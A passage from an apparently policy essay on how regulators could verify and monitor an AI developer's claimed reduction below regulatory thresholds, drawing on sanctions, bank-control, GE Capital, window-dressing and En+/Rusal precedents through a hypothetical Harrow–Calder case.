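Davis Polk finds the new test "hard to square" with the 50 Percent Rule. By the firm's account, OFAC based that rule only on ownership because it valued clarity over covering every possible company, and it accepted that a sanctioned person might control a company that was not frozen. The exception for sham sales seemed to cover people who secretly kept an ownership interest, but the advisory refers to interests of any kind, which might include the ability merely to direct a company or benefit from it. Davis Polk sees no limit that would keep this exception from overriding the rule. It also objects that OFAC penalised people who had relied on legal advice based on the published rule.

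Asking whether a sale really happened doesn't change the 50 Percent Rule, because the rule has always applied to true holdings. If two of Calder's buyers are fronts, its true holding is 38%, and a regulator can apply any fixed threshold to that figure. Davis Polk's objection is stronger for the enforcement cases. OFAC based those on who had supplied the money and who influenced decisions, without pointing to a hidden ownership stake, so someone who had read only the 50 Percent Rule could not have predicted the results.

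An AI regulator could avoid much of the dispute by first correcting the register for any sham holdings and then applying the legal test to the corrected figures. Under the state AI laws that test is control, so the second step would still require judgement, but everyone would know which facts were being judged.

### Presumptions that a company can rebut

Banking law has a compromise between a fixed threshold and case-by-case judgement. The regulator presumes control from a few simple facts, and the investor can then rebut the presumption with evidence. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Control proceedings*, the more votes an investor has, the fewer other ties it takes to trigger the presumption. An investor with 5% of the votes triggers it if its dealings with the company make up 10% of the company's revenue or expenses. With 10% of the votes, dealings of 5% are enough, and with 15%,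 dealings of 2%. An investor with less than 10% of the votes and none of the listed ties is presumed not to have control.

The rule is stricter for former owners. If an investor controlled a company at any time in the past two years and still holds 15% or more of any class of voting shares, the Federal Reserve presumes that the investor remains in control, unless an unaffiliated buyer now holds at least half of every class. The Federal Reserve (2020) explained that an investor may keep its influence even after a substantial sale, and cited a 1943 court ruling that control exercised "for so long and so extensively" does not end in an instant. Some commenters wanted a higher threshold or no such presumption, but the Federal Reserve kept the presumption at 15%.

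Suppose Calder had kept 20% of Harrow instead of 30%. It would be below the 25% line but, under this rule, would remain the presumed controller until January 2029. After that, its cloud contract with Harrow could still trigger the presumption. Harrow buys $20 million of services a year from Calder. If Harrow spends $400 million a year, that is 5% of its expenses, above the 2% limit for a holder of 15% or more. Calder could avoid that by selling down to 9%, where the limit is 10%, and an honest seller can work all this out before it sells.

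An older banking presumption fits Calder's loans even better. Until Congress repealed it in 1996, the law presumed that a seller still controlled the shares if the buyer owed it money or the two shared directors. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Presumption of continued control under section 2(g)(3)* explains that the sale stayed valid, but the seller had to keep obeying banking law until the Federal Reserve lifted the presumption. Ordinary business loans of up to 10% of the price were exempt if they weren't secured by the transferred shares. Calder's loans would fail on both points. The Federal Reserve lifted the presumption "in a great many cases", so the rule must have delayed many sellers who had done nothing wrong.

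The procedure is also worth copying. The Federal Reserve sends the investor a preliminary finding of control with the facts behind it. The investor has 30 days to accept the finding and propose a way to end its control, or to contest it. An investor that doesn't reply loses the right to submit more evidence. If important facts are in dispute, the Federal Reserve holds a hearing on request before it issues a final order.

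European AI law already puts the burden of proof on the developer in one situation. According to the European Commission's *Article 52*, a provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of its model passing the compute threshold, and may argue that the model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk. If the provider can't support this argument, the Commission must reject it and the model stays in the stricter category. This is reasonable because the provider has the model and the test results.

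### How GE Capital left special supervision

Large companies can also shrink openly, in stages, and persuade a regulator to release them from special supervision. In July 2013 the Financial Stability Oversight Council, a committee of American financial regulators, placed GE Capital, the finance arm of the manufacturer General Electric (GE), under such supervision because its failure could have damaged the financial system. GE announced in April 2015 that it would sell most of the business, and the council released GE Capital on 28 June 2016. It was the first company the council had released, according to Davis Polk, which advised GE Capital. The council made its decision by weighing all the circumstances, the kind of judgement Davis Polk objects to when OFAC makes it.

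The Financial Stability Oversight Council (2016) published its reasons, with these figures:

| | End of 2012 | End of 2015, adjusted for later sales |
|---|---|---|
| Total assets | $549 billion | $265 billion |
| Short-term funding | $98 billion | $14 billion |
| Commercial paper (part of short-term funding) | $43 billion | $5 billion |
| Loans to consumers | $72 billion | $4 billion |
| Cash and other highly liquid assets | $57 billion | $77 billion |

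GE Capital had disposed of about $272 billion of assets, including $99 billion of commercial lending and leasing, $87 billion in the consumer-credit company Synchrony, and $50 billion of commercial property.

The council did not simply conclude that a smaller company was a safer one. In 2013 it had identified three ways in which trouble at GE Capital could spread, and it now checked each of them:

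- **Losses to lenders.** GE Capital had been the largest American issuer of commercial paper, a form of short-term debt that companies sell to investors. Money-market funds held much of it, and a default could have started a run on those funds. By the end of 2015 they held none.
- **Forced sales.** A company that can't renew its short-term debt may have to sell assets quickly, which pushes down prices for everyone. GE Capital's liquid assets now exceeded its short-term funding and the long-term debt due within a year.
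- **Loss of a service.** GE Capital had lent to 57 million American consumers and 201,000 small businesses. It had since stopped lending to both groups.

Some ties remained. GE guaranteed or had taken over nearly all of GE Capital's debt, and gave GE Capital a credit line of about $42 billion. GE itself could borrow from 44 financial institutions, so trouble at GE Capital could still affect them indirectly. The council acknowledged this and judged the remaining risk acceptable.

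If Calder guaranteed the debts of the funds that bought its shares, the guarantee would be evidence against the sale being genuine. But the council counted GE's guarantee in GE Capital's favour, because it was asking whether GE Capital's failure would hurt lenders, and GE had never claimed to have given up the company. A regulator therefore has to judge each remaining tie by what the regulator's own rule is meant to prevent.

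The council also counted only the sales that GE Capital had completed. The company had finished more than 80% of its planned reduction when it applied in March 2016, according to American Banker's *GE Capital Asks Regulators to Rescind SIFI Label*. Announcing the plan had not suspended its duties. In July 2015 the Federal Reserve (2015) ordered it to meet capital and liquidity rules from January 2016, and added stress tests and governance rules that would apply only if it was still under special supervision in 2018. Tarullo explained in *Opening Statement by Governor Daniel K. Tarullo* that the law required the Federal Reserve to regulate the company once the council had designated it. GE Capital left special supervision before the later rules took effect, so it avoided the cost of preparing fully for them.

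The public can't check the whole decision. Many of the published figures come from GE's own summary of its application, although the council also had confidential evidence and consulted the company's American and British supervisors. The decision gave other companies little guidance. The Bipartisan Policy Center asked whether a smaller reduction would have been enough, and found this hard to answer because the council judges each company separately.

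#### Why an AI case is harder

Once GE Capital had sold a loan, it could no longer collect the payments, and its balance sheet showed that it no longer held the loan. An AI regulator can find that Harrow deleted every known copy of a model it sold, but weights can be copied, so the regulator can't honestly rule out that Harrow still has a copy no one has found.

GE Capital had to stay under supervision until two-thirds of the council voted to release it. Harrow, by contrast, leaves the large category automatically when its revenue falls, so its heavier duties could end before any regulator has reviewed its case.

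### What a warning flag is worth

Suppose a regulator reviews 100 reductions, of which 10 are shams. Its review catches 80% of the shams and wrongly flags 10% of the genuine cases. It therefore flags 17 cases, of which 8 (47%) are shams and 9 are genuine. If the regulator penalised everyone it flagged, it would penalise more genuine reductions than shams, and two shams would still be among the 83 cases it cleared.

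The flag is still useful because it raises the chance of a sham from 10% to 47%. That is ample reason to ask for bank records but not enough for a fine, and it falls just short of the ordinary civil standard of more likely than not.

The figure also depends on how common shams are. If only 2 of the 100 reductions were shams, about 14% of the cases flagged by the same review would be actual shams, compared with about 77% if 30 were shams. Nobody knows how common shams are among AI developers.

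Independent evidence changes the odds quickly. Before the review, the odds of a sham are 1 to 9. A flag is eight times as likely in a sham as in a genuine case (80% against 10%), so it multiplies the odds by eight, making them 8 to 9. If the regulator then runs an equally accurate check that is independent of the review, and it also raises a flag, the odds become 64 to 9, or about 88%. If the second check raises no flag, the chance of a sham falls to about one in six.

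Multiplying the odds for each of two checks works only if the checks would go wrong for different reasons. A seller that urgently needs cash may accept a low price, sell at a suspicious moment and lend the buyer part of the money. These three warning signs would then have the same innocent cause, so multiplying the odds by eight for each would be a serious mistake. A bank's record of who supplied the money and a fund's record of how it decided to vote come from different people, so they are much less likely to mislead in the same way.

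A regulator that acted only when both checks flagged a reduction would catch 64% of shams instead of 80%. It should therefore open an inquiry after one flag and save its most severe measures for cases where independent evidence supports the flag.

### Four possible outcomes

A regulator that can only approve or punish will sometimes have to be too lenient or too harsh. Choosing among four outcomes would let it match its response to what it found.

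| Outcome | Kind of failure found | Cost to an honest seller |
|---|---|---|
| Accept | None, or every warning sign has a documented explanation | Legal fees and some delay |
| Accept with conditions | The transfer is real, but the seller keeps a tie that it could give up, such as a veto over new loans | It loses a right that it may have paid for |
| Keep duties in force until later stages are complete | The steps so far are real, but the claimed result depends on steps still to come or on missing evidence | Perhaps another year of audits and reports |
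| Treat the reduction as void and penalise | The seller secretly kept the power or economic interest it said it had given up | Fines, backdated duties and a damaged reputation, all undeserved |

The regulator should need stronger evidence for decisions that would do more harm if they were wrong. An unnecessary audit wastes money, but a mistaken finding of fraud can ruin a company that is trying to raise funds. It is therefore fair to make the developer prove that a reduction is genuine if failing to do so only means that its existing duties continue. The regulator should have to prove concealment before it imposes a penalty.

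A regulator should treat a reduction as void only for the purposes of the AI law. The funds would still own their shares, just as sales stayed valid under the old banking presumption. The regulator should decide separately whether to penalise anyone. If Calder hid the loans from Harrow's managers, the regulator can disregard the sham holdings without fining Harrow heavily for loans it didn't know about.

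Only some regulators can choose among these outcomes today. Since 2 August 2026, the EU's AI Office has been able to demand documents, examine models, order corrective measures, and fine a provider up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). An American attorney general can sue, decline to sue or settle on agreed conditions, but can't keep the heavier duties in force for a developer that has really fallen below $500 million. A legislature would have to add that power, preferably with a deadline for the regulator's decision so that an honest seller isn't held to those duties indefinitely. Until then, a developer might agree to an extra year of duties in return for a written assurance that the state won't sue.

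For Harrow, the regulator would start by correcting the share register. It has good reason to count the two funds that borrowed from Calder as Calder's, which raises Calder's holding from 30% to 38%. The six independent funds hold 24%, the two silent funds hold 8%, and scattered investors hold the remaining 30%. If half of the scattered shares and all of the others vote, 85% of Harrow's shares are voted. Calder then has 45% of the votes cast if the silent funds are counted as independent, and 54% if they are counted as Calder's.

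The case depends on two funds that won't answer. If the regulator has to prove control, Harrow's exit stands, because the funds' silence alone doesn't show that Calder supplied the money. Under a presumption like the one for former owners of banks, Harrow would remain a large developer until the funds disclosed their accounts or Calder sold more shares. The regulator should also look at how the two funds have voted. Harrow could show this from its own shareholder meeting records, without the funds' help.

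## Checking that the reduction lasts

Suppose the two silent funds show that they bought their Harrow shares with their own investors' money, and the regulator accepts that Harrow left the large category on 1 January 2029. Calder could still buy the shares in February, or Harrow could take back the medical company that summer. A developer that knows when a regulator will measure it can also shrink just before the date and grow again soon after. Its records for that day would be accurate, but the regulator could learn very little from them about the rest of the year.

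### How large banks shrink in December

The best evidence of this behaviour comes from banking. Regulators make global systemically important banks (G-SIBs), whose failure could damage the whole financial system, hold extra capital worth 1 to 3.5% of their risk-weighted assets. The amount depends on a score that combines twelve indicators, such as total size and cross-border lending. The score is roughly the bank's share of all the activity in a sample of large banks, measured in basis points (hundredths of a percentage point). Scores are grouped into ranges, or buckets, of 100 basis points, and each higher bucket requires more capital. The scores have used year-end figures, so a bank just above a boundary could hold less capital by being smaller on 31 December.

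Behn, Mangiante and colleagues (2019), in *Behind the scenes of the beauty contest*, tested whether banks did this, using quarterly data on 97 euro area banks from 2014 to 2017. Of these, 22 had to report for the scoring exercise, including 8 G-SIBs. Official scores exist only for the year-end, so the researchers approximated quarterly scores from eight of the twelve indicators. They then compared the reporting banks' year-end changes with those of the other 75. Reporting banks cut their scores by about 3 basis points at year-end, and G-SIBs cut theirs by a further 8.

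A cut of 11 basis points is about a ninth of a bucket. If scores were spread evenly, it would move roughly one G-SIB in nine to a lower bucket. But banks near a boundary made larger cuts, as did banks with a lot of repo business, meaning short-term loans secured on bonds and similar assets, which can be wound down quickly. The larger cuts near boundaries are the best evidence that banks were trying to reach a lower bucket. Levies based on year-end balance sheets also give banks in some countries a reason to shrink, but that reason is no stronger near a bucket boundary.

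Garcia, Lewrick and Sečnik (2021), in *Is window dressing by banks systemically important?*, found that some banks in the European Union shrank enough at year-end to lower their extra capital requirements as global systemically important banks (G-SIBs) or to stay off the G-SIB list. Jones, covering the paper for Reuters, reported that three banks would otherwise have joined the list, and ten would have been in a higher capital bucket in at least one year. Pliszka and Schlam (2025) found in a worldwide sample that G-SIBs cut their year-end exposures about twice as much as other banks, and reversed the cuts early in the next year.

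The industry disputes this. Three financial trade associations, GFMA, IIF and ISDA, argue in *GFMA IIF ISDA Response BCBS G SIB window dressing consultation* that regulators lack robust evidence of window dressing. The Financial Services Forum, which represents the largest American banks, examined American data from 2018 to 2023 in *GSIB Scores and Window Dressing* and found no clear case of it. The objection is partly sound. Smaller banks also shrink in December, so about half of the G-SIBs' cut in Pliszka and Schlam's results may have nothing to do with the scores. American banks may also behave differently from European ones. But ordinary seasonal business doesn't explain why European banks near a boundary shrink more.

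The Basel Committee, which sets international standards for banks, agreed with the researchers. Its *Global systemically important banks* (2024) called window dressing unacceptable and proposed that banks report yearly averages for indicators that measure a stock, such as total assets. The Basel Committee (2026) published its final amendments on 16 October. In March 2026, the Federal Reserve proposed using averages for some indicators now measured on one date a year. It also proposed smaller jumps in capital requirements at the boundaries, which would reduce the reward for a small cut. The state AI laws have a very large jump in requirements at $500 million.

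### Averages for compute, revenue and control

Suppose a future law capped the number of chips a developer may use, and one developer used 50,000 chips for eleven months and 10,000 in December. A count on 31 December would give 10,000, but the average of the twelve monthly figures would be (11 × 50,000 + 10,000) ÷ 12, or about 46,700.

An average based on too few readings can be misleading. If the regulator averaged four quarter-end counts, the developer could drop to 10,000 chips on those four days and report an average of 10,000, even though the daily average would be about 49,600. Providers log jobs continuously, so daily figures should take little more work to produce than quarterly ones.

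An average takes months to show a genuine reduction in full. A developer that goes from 50,000 chips to 10,000 at the end of June still averages 30,000 for the year. An average can also hide a short burst of heavy use. The training run in the earlier example used 20,000 chips for 100 days, which averages only about 5,500 chips over a year if those chips are idle the rest of the time. A regulator concerned about training should therefore also check the total number of operations.

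The state revenue test already counts a whole year's revenue, so low revenue in December makes little difference unless the developer is close to the threshold. A developer that earns $520 million evenly through the year could give customers December free and charge them double in January. If its accounts recorded no income for December and double for January, its revenue would be about $477 million in the first year and $563 million in the second, and it would avoid the heavier duties for a year. Accounting rules may require it to spread the income over both months, so the regulator should use audited accounts and compare December and January with the months on either side.

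Averaging votes over the year doesn't work for control, because an investor with 60% of the votes for six months and none for the other six averages 30%, even though it had control for half the year. A better rule would count a company as an affiliate if it had control on any day of the year. If control were tested only on 1 January, Calder could avoid being counted by moving shares to a friendly fund over the new year.

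### En+ and Rusal

The United States has already tried to make a reduction last. In April 2018 it sanctioned the Russian billionaire Oleg Deripaska, the energy and metals group he controlled, En+, and its subsidiary Rusal, the world's second-largest aluminium producer. The companies negotiated for eight months to get off the sanctions list. U.S. Treasury (2018) set out the terms in a letter to Congress on 19 December, and on 27 January OFAC (2019) removed En+, Rusal and a power company that En+ owned from the list but kept Deripaska on it.

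| What the Treasury wanted to limit | What the companies agreed to |
|---|---|
| Ownership | Deripaska's stake in En+ falls from about 70% to 44.95% and can never rise |
| Votes | Deripaska casts at most 35% of the votes, and a trust casts the rest in line with the majority of the other shareholders' shares |
| Votes of friendly shareholders | Independent outsiders vote the shares of people with family or professional ties to Deripaska |
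| Board | Eight of En+'s twelve directors are independent of Deripaska, up from three independent directors before |
| Money | Deripaska receives no cash for the shares, and dividends go into a blocked account |
| Later changes | Monthly certificates, audits, board minutes, and immediate notice of changes to directors, shareholdings or company rules |

If every share had been voted and the trust had opposed Deripaska, he would have needed another 15 percentage points to win, or just over a quarter of the shares that other people held. The German Marshall Fund's *Deripaska, EN+, and Rusal* estimated from a 2017 prospectus that his former wife and her father held 10 to 12%. Without the rule on friendly shareholders, they could have supplied most of the votes he needed.

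The German Marshall Fund called the result something of a draw. Deripaska and people with current or recent family links to him apparently still owned most of En+, even though they could not vote all their shares. Some of Deripaska's shares went to VTB, a Russian state bank, which held them as security for a $950 million loan. The Treasury stressed that Deripaska would receive no cash, but he would still benefit from having debt cancelled. Nobody disclosed how much debt VTB would forgive or what the shares were worth, so outsiders could not tell whether the terms were generous. Leading Senate Democrats also questioned whether the changes were enough to end Deripaska's control.

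The Treasury may not have been able to get much more. Aluminium prices had risen almost 40% in the two weeks after the sanctions, and Rusal plants in several countries faced closure. If Deripaska had walked away from the talks, the damage would have spread well beyond Russia. An AI regulator could have a similar problem with a developer whose models hospitals and banks depend on.

Commentary published with *Agreement Between En+ Group PLC, UC Rusal, and OFAC* also suggests that influence by Deripaska short of control might not breach the agreement, although the Treasury had promised in its letter to watch for attempts to influence the companies. Greg Barker, the En+ chairman who negotiated the deal, acknowledged that Deripaska had not left the company altogether.

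#### What happened after the sanctions ended

In March 2019 an outside firm was checking the phone and email records of a small group of Rusal executives and directors for contact with Deripaska, according to Reuters' *U.S-Hired Firm Audits Russia's Rusal For Compliance With Sanctions Deal* (2019). Neither Rusal nor Reuters' sources said what the firm found.

In December 2020 Bloomberg reported that European officials had told the United States that Deripaska still had significant day-to-day influence over both companies. According to the report, which AJOT carried as *Deripaska's Rusal role was flagged for U.S. sanctions review*, the officials alleged that he had asked an executive to press Western governments to block Chinese aluminium, and had directed Rusal employees in a campaign against the management of another company, Norilsk Nickel.

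En+, Rusal and Deripaska's lawyers denied the allegations. En+'s law firm said that independent auditors with full access reported to the Treasury, and that neither had ever raised them. The officials were anonymous, and the Treasury would not say whether such conduct would breach the deal. The allegations are specific enough to investigate but don't prove a breach. The auditors' silence is some evidence for En+, but how much depends on which records they examined and whether anyone could have used a private phone. A regulator could publish a short yearly statement of what its monitor checked and whether it found a breach, without revealing business secrets.

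OFAC has set stricter conditions for selling the foreign business of Lukoil, a Russian oil company under sanctions since October 2025. According to Lewis Brisbois' *OFAC Widens The Door On Lukoil Divestments*, OFAC expects a buyer to cut all of the business's ties with Lukoil, rules out share swaps, and wants to review any later sale of important assets. En+ used a share swap with the mining company Glencore to reduce Deripaska's percentage. The stricter approach also leaves less to monitor, because if Calder sold all its shares in Harrow and ended its contracts, a regulator would have no remaining votes or dividends to watch.

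### Tools for monitoring a reduction

A monitoring trustee is an independent person or firm that checks whether a company keeps its promises. The trustee would read Harrow's contracts, board minutes and records of shareholder votes, and interview its managers. Harrow could pay the fees, but the regulator should approve the appointment and have sole power to end it. Otherwise Harrow could replace a trustee for asking difficult questions.

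A ban on buying back shares should cover purchases by the seller's affiliates and by anyone the seller finances. It should also cover increases in the seller's stake that happen without the seller buying shares. Suppose Harrow has 100 million shares and Calder owns 30 million. If Harrow buys 10 million shares from other investors and cancels them, Calder's stake rises to 33.3%. Calder should then have to sell the excess or give up the votes on it.

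Harrow and Calder should report new contracts with each other before they take effect. The duty should apply to the total over twelve months, so Harrow and Calder can't avoid it by splitting one large contract into ten small ones. En+ had to report planned changes to its shareholdings, board and founding documents, which gave OFAC time to object.

Transitional services, such as payroll or software support from the seller, need a fixed end date. If they stop too early, the new business may fail, and if they continue for years, the seller can threaten to withdraw them. One extension with the regulator's consent would usually be enough.

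Unannounced checks of computing logs work best when the auditor keeps a copy. If someone later deletes a job from the log, the auditor can detect the change by comparing the log with the copy. Without logs, a few site visits would often miss a short reversal. If Harrow secretly took back 10,000 chips for 30 days in a year, the chance that at least one visit would fall within that period is 29% with four visits on random days and 64% with twelve.

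An outside evaluator who works inside the developer, as OpenAI and Anthropic have promised to allow, could notice informal ties that a trustee would miss. At Harrow, the evaluator might learn that researchers still send their plans to Calder for comment. An evaluator who stays for years may become too friendly with the staff, so the regulator should rotate evaluators. Full-time access would be excessive for a small developer unless it still trained or operated frontier models.

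### How often divested businesses succeed

A reduction can also fail when everyone acts in good faith. If Wexley bought Harrow's model and then went bankrupt, Harrow might be the only company able to take the model back.

The FTC (2017) studied the results of 89 merger orders from 2006 to 2012, which affected 400 markets and included 79 divestitures to 121 buyers. For 50 of the orders, its staff interviewed nearly 200 businesses and collected sales data from almost as many. According to Hughes Hubbard's *FTC Issues Report Confirming the Effectiveness of Its Own Merger Remedies*, about 20% of these 50 orders failed to maintain or restore competition. Sales of complete businesses succeeded more often than sales of selected assets.

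Arnold & Porter report that 78% of orders were likely to succeed when buyers raised no concerns about the sale process, against 56% when they did. Those concerns included too little time to examine the business, and poor supply or transitional services. Interviewing the buyer soon after the sale can therefore help a regulator judge whether an order is likely to succeed.

The FTC measured whether buyers competed, not whether they were independent. A buyer might compete well and still take orders from the seller, or be fully independent and fail. The study also ended too early to include two later orders, involving the car-rental company Hertz and the supermarket chain Albertsons, in which the buyers went bankrupt within a year. But the distinction between whole businesses and selected assets is useful for AI. Harrow's medical division had its own customers and income, so it had a better start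 than a buyer that received a model's weights without the engineers who made them. The regulator should watch sales of selected assets more closely.

### A schedule for the first three years

The schedule below assumes that Harrow leaves the large category on 1 January 2029 and that Calder keeps 30%. It begins with the exit filing proposed earlier, and the checks become less frequent if the first year goes well.

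| When | What to check | Who checks it | What reopens the case |
|---|---|---|---|
| By April 2029 | The exit filing against Harrow's audited accounts for 2028 | Regulator | Revenue above $500 million, or an agreement missing from the filing |
| Monthly in 2029, then quarterly | Signed certificates from Harrow and Calder that list new contracts, loans and share deals | Trustee | A false certificate, or one that stays missing after a reminder |
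| Quarterly in 2029, then twice a year | Share register, shareholder votes and board minutes | Trustee | Calder's stake rises above 30%, or the funds start taking voting instructions from it |
| Six random days in 2029, then three a year | Tarn's logs, compared with the auditor's earlier copies | Technical auditor | Unreported training, or altered entries |
| 31 December 2029 | Whether the medical company still relies on Harrow's staff or systems | Trustee | Services that continue without the regulator's consent |
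| Each year from 2030, once accounts are ready | The previous year's revenue, month by month, and who was an affiliate | Regulator | Total revenue above $500 million, or unexplained shifts between December and January |
| Before any buyback | Plans to take back shares, the medical company or the chips | Regulator | A purchase that restores control or that the companies had agreed on before the exit |
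| December 2031 | The trustee's final report and interviews with former staff | Regulator | Evidence that someone hid a tie at the start |

If Harrow's own revenue rises above $500 million because it has won more customers, the heavier duties return the following January, even though nobody has done anything wrong. The other events would only start an inquiry, since something like a late certificate may have an innocent cause, such as a staff absence.

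The log checks are needed only if Harrow's exit depends partly on having stopped training, as Harrow might argue in Illinois, or if a future law caps compute. They would waste money in a case that depended only on revenue.

If Harrow buys back the medical company in 2030, as the board paper in one version of the story provided, the regulator should compare the terms with documents from before the spin-off. A price agreed in 2027 would suggest that Harrow never meant to give the business up. If Harrow decided to buy it only in 2030, after the medical company had run into trouble, the purchase would be an ordinary rescue, although the medical company's revenue would still count from then on.

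### Supervising a company the law no longer covers

The Treasury could impose so many conditions on En+ because it decided whether the company left the sanctions list and could relist it for breaking the agreement. A state regulator has no such power over Harrow's exit, and Harrow may have no duty to cooperate by the time monitoring would begin.

Harrow still has to report safety incidents in California and New York. An attorney general can ordinarily investigate whether Harrow broke the law before 2029 and whether it has really left the category. But an investigation like this needs some reason for suspicion and can't easily become three years of routine checks.

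The state could also make monitoring a condition of the written assurance suggested earlier. Harrow might accept if it was about to raise money, because investors dislike uncertainty about possible fines. The agreement should bind Calder too, since Harrow can't promise that Calder won't buy more shares. A developer with something to hide would probably refuse to sign, so voluntary agreements can't be the only safeguard.

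New York's office might use its rulemaking power to make every frontier developer keep records and report any reversal of a reduction. A court could object if the rule gave small developers duties that the legislature had reserved for large ones. It would be safer for the legislature to give former large developers a few duties, such as keeping records, answering questions and giving notice before a buyback. These duties should be far lighter than the ones they replace, or an honest company would get little relief from leaving the large-developer category.

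The three-year period is a judgement, and no study shows that it is the right length. It covers the two-year banking presumption about former controllers, plus another year to catch companies that wait for the presumption to end. The council that released GE Capital counted only completed sales, so it had fewer promises to monitor. By contrast, the En+ agreement lasts for as long as Deripaska is under sanctions, which makes sense because he could keep up to 44.95% of the shares.

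A regulator should need fresh evidence to extend the whole programme beyond three years. A single duty may reasonably last longer if the risk it addresses does. For example, if Calder has an option to buy back Harrow shares until 2035, its duty to give notice before using that option should also last until 2035, even though the trustee's work ended in 2031.
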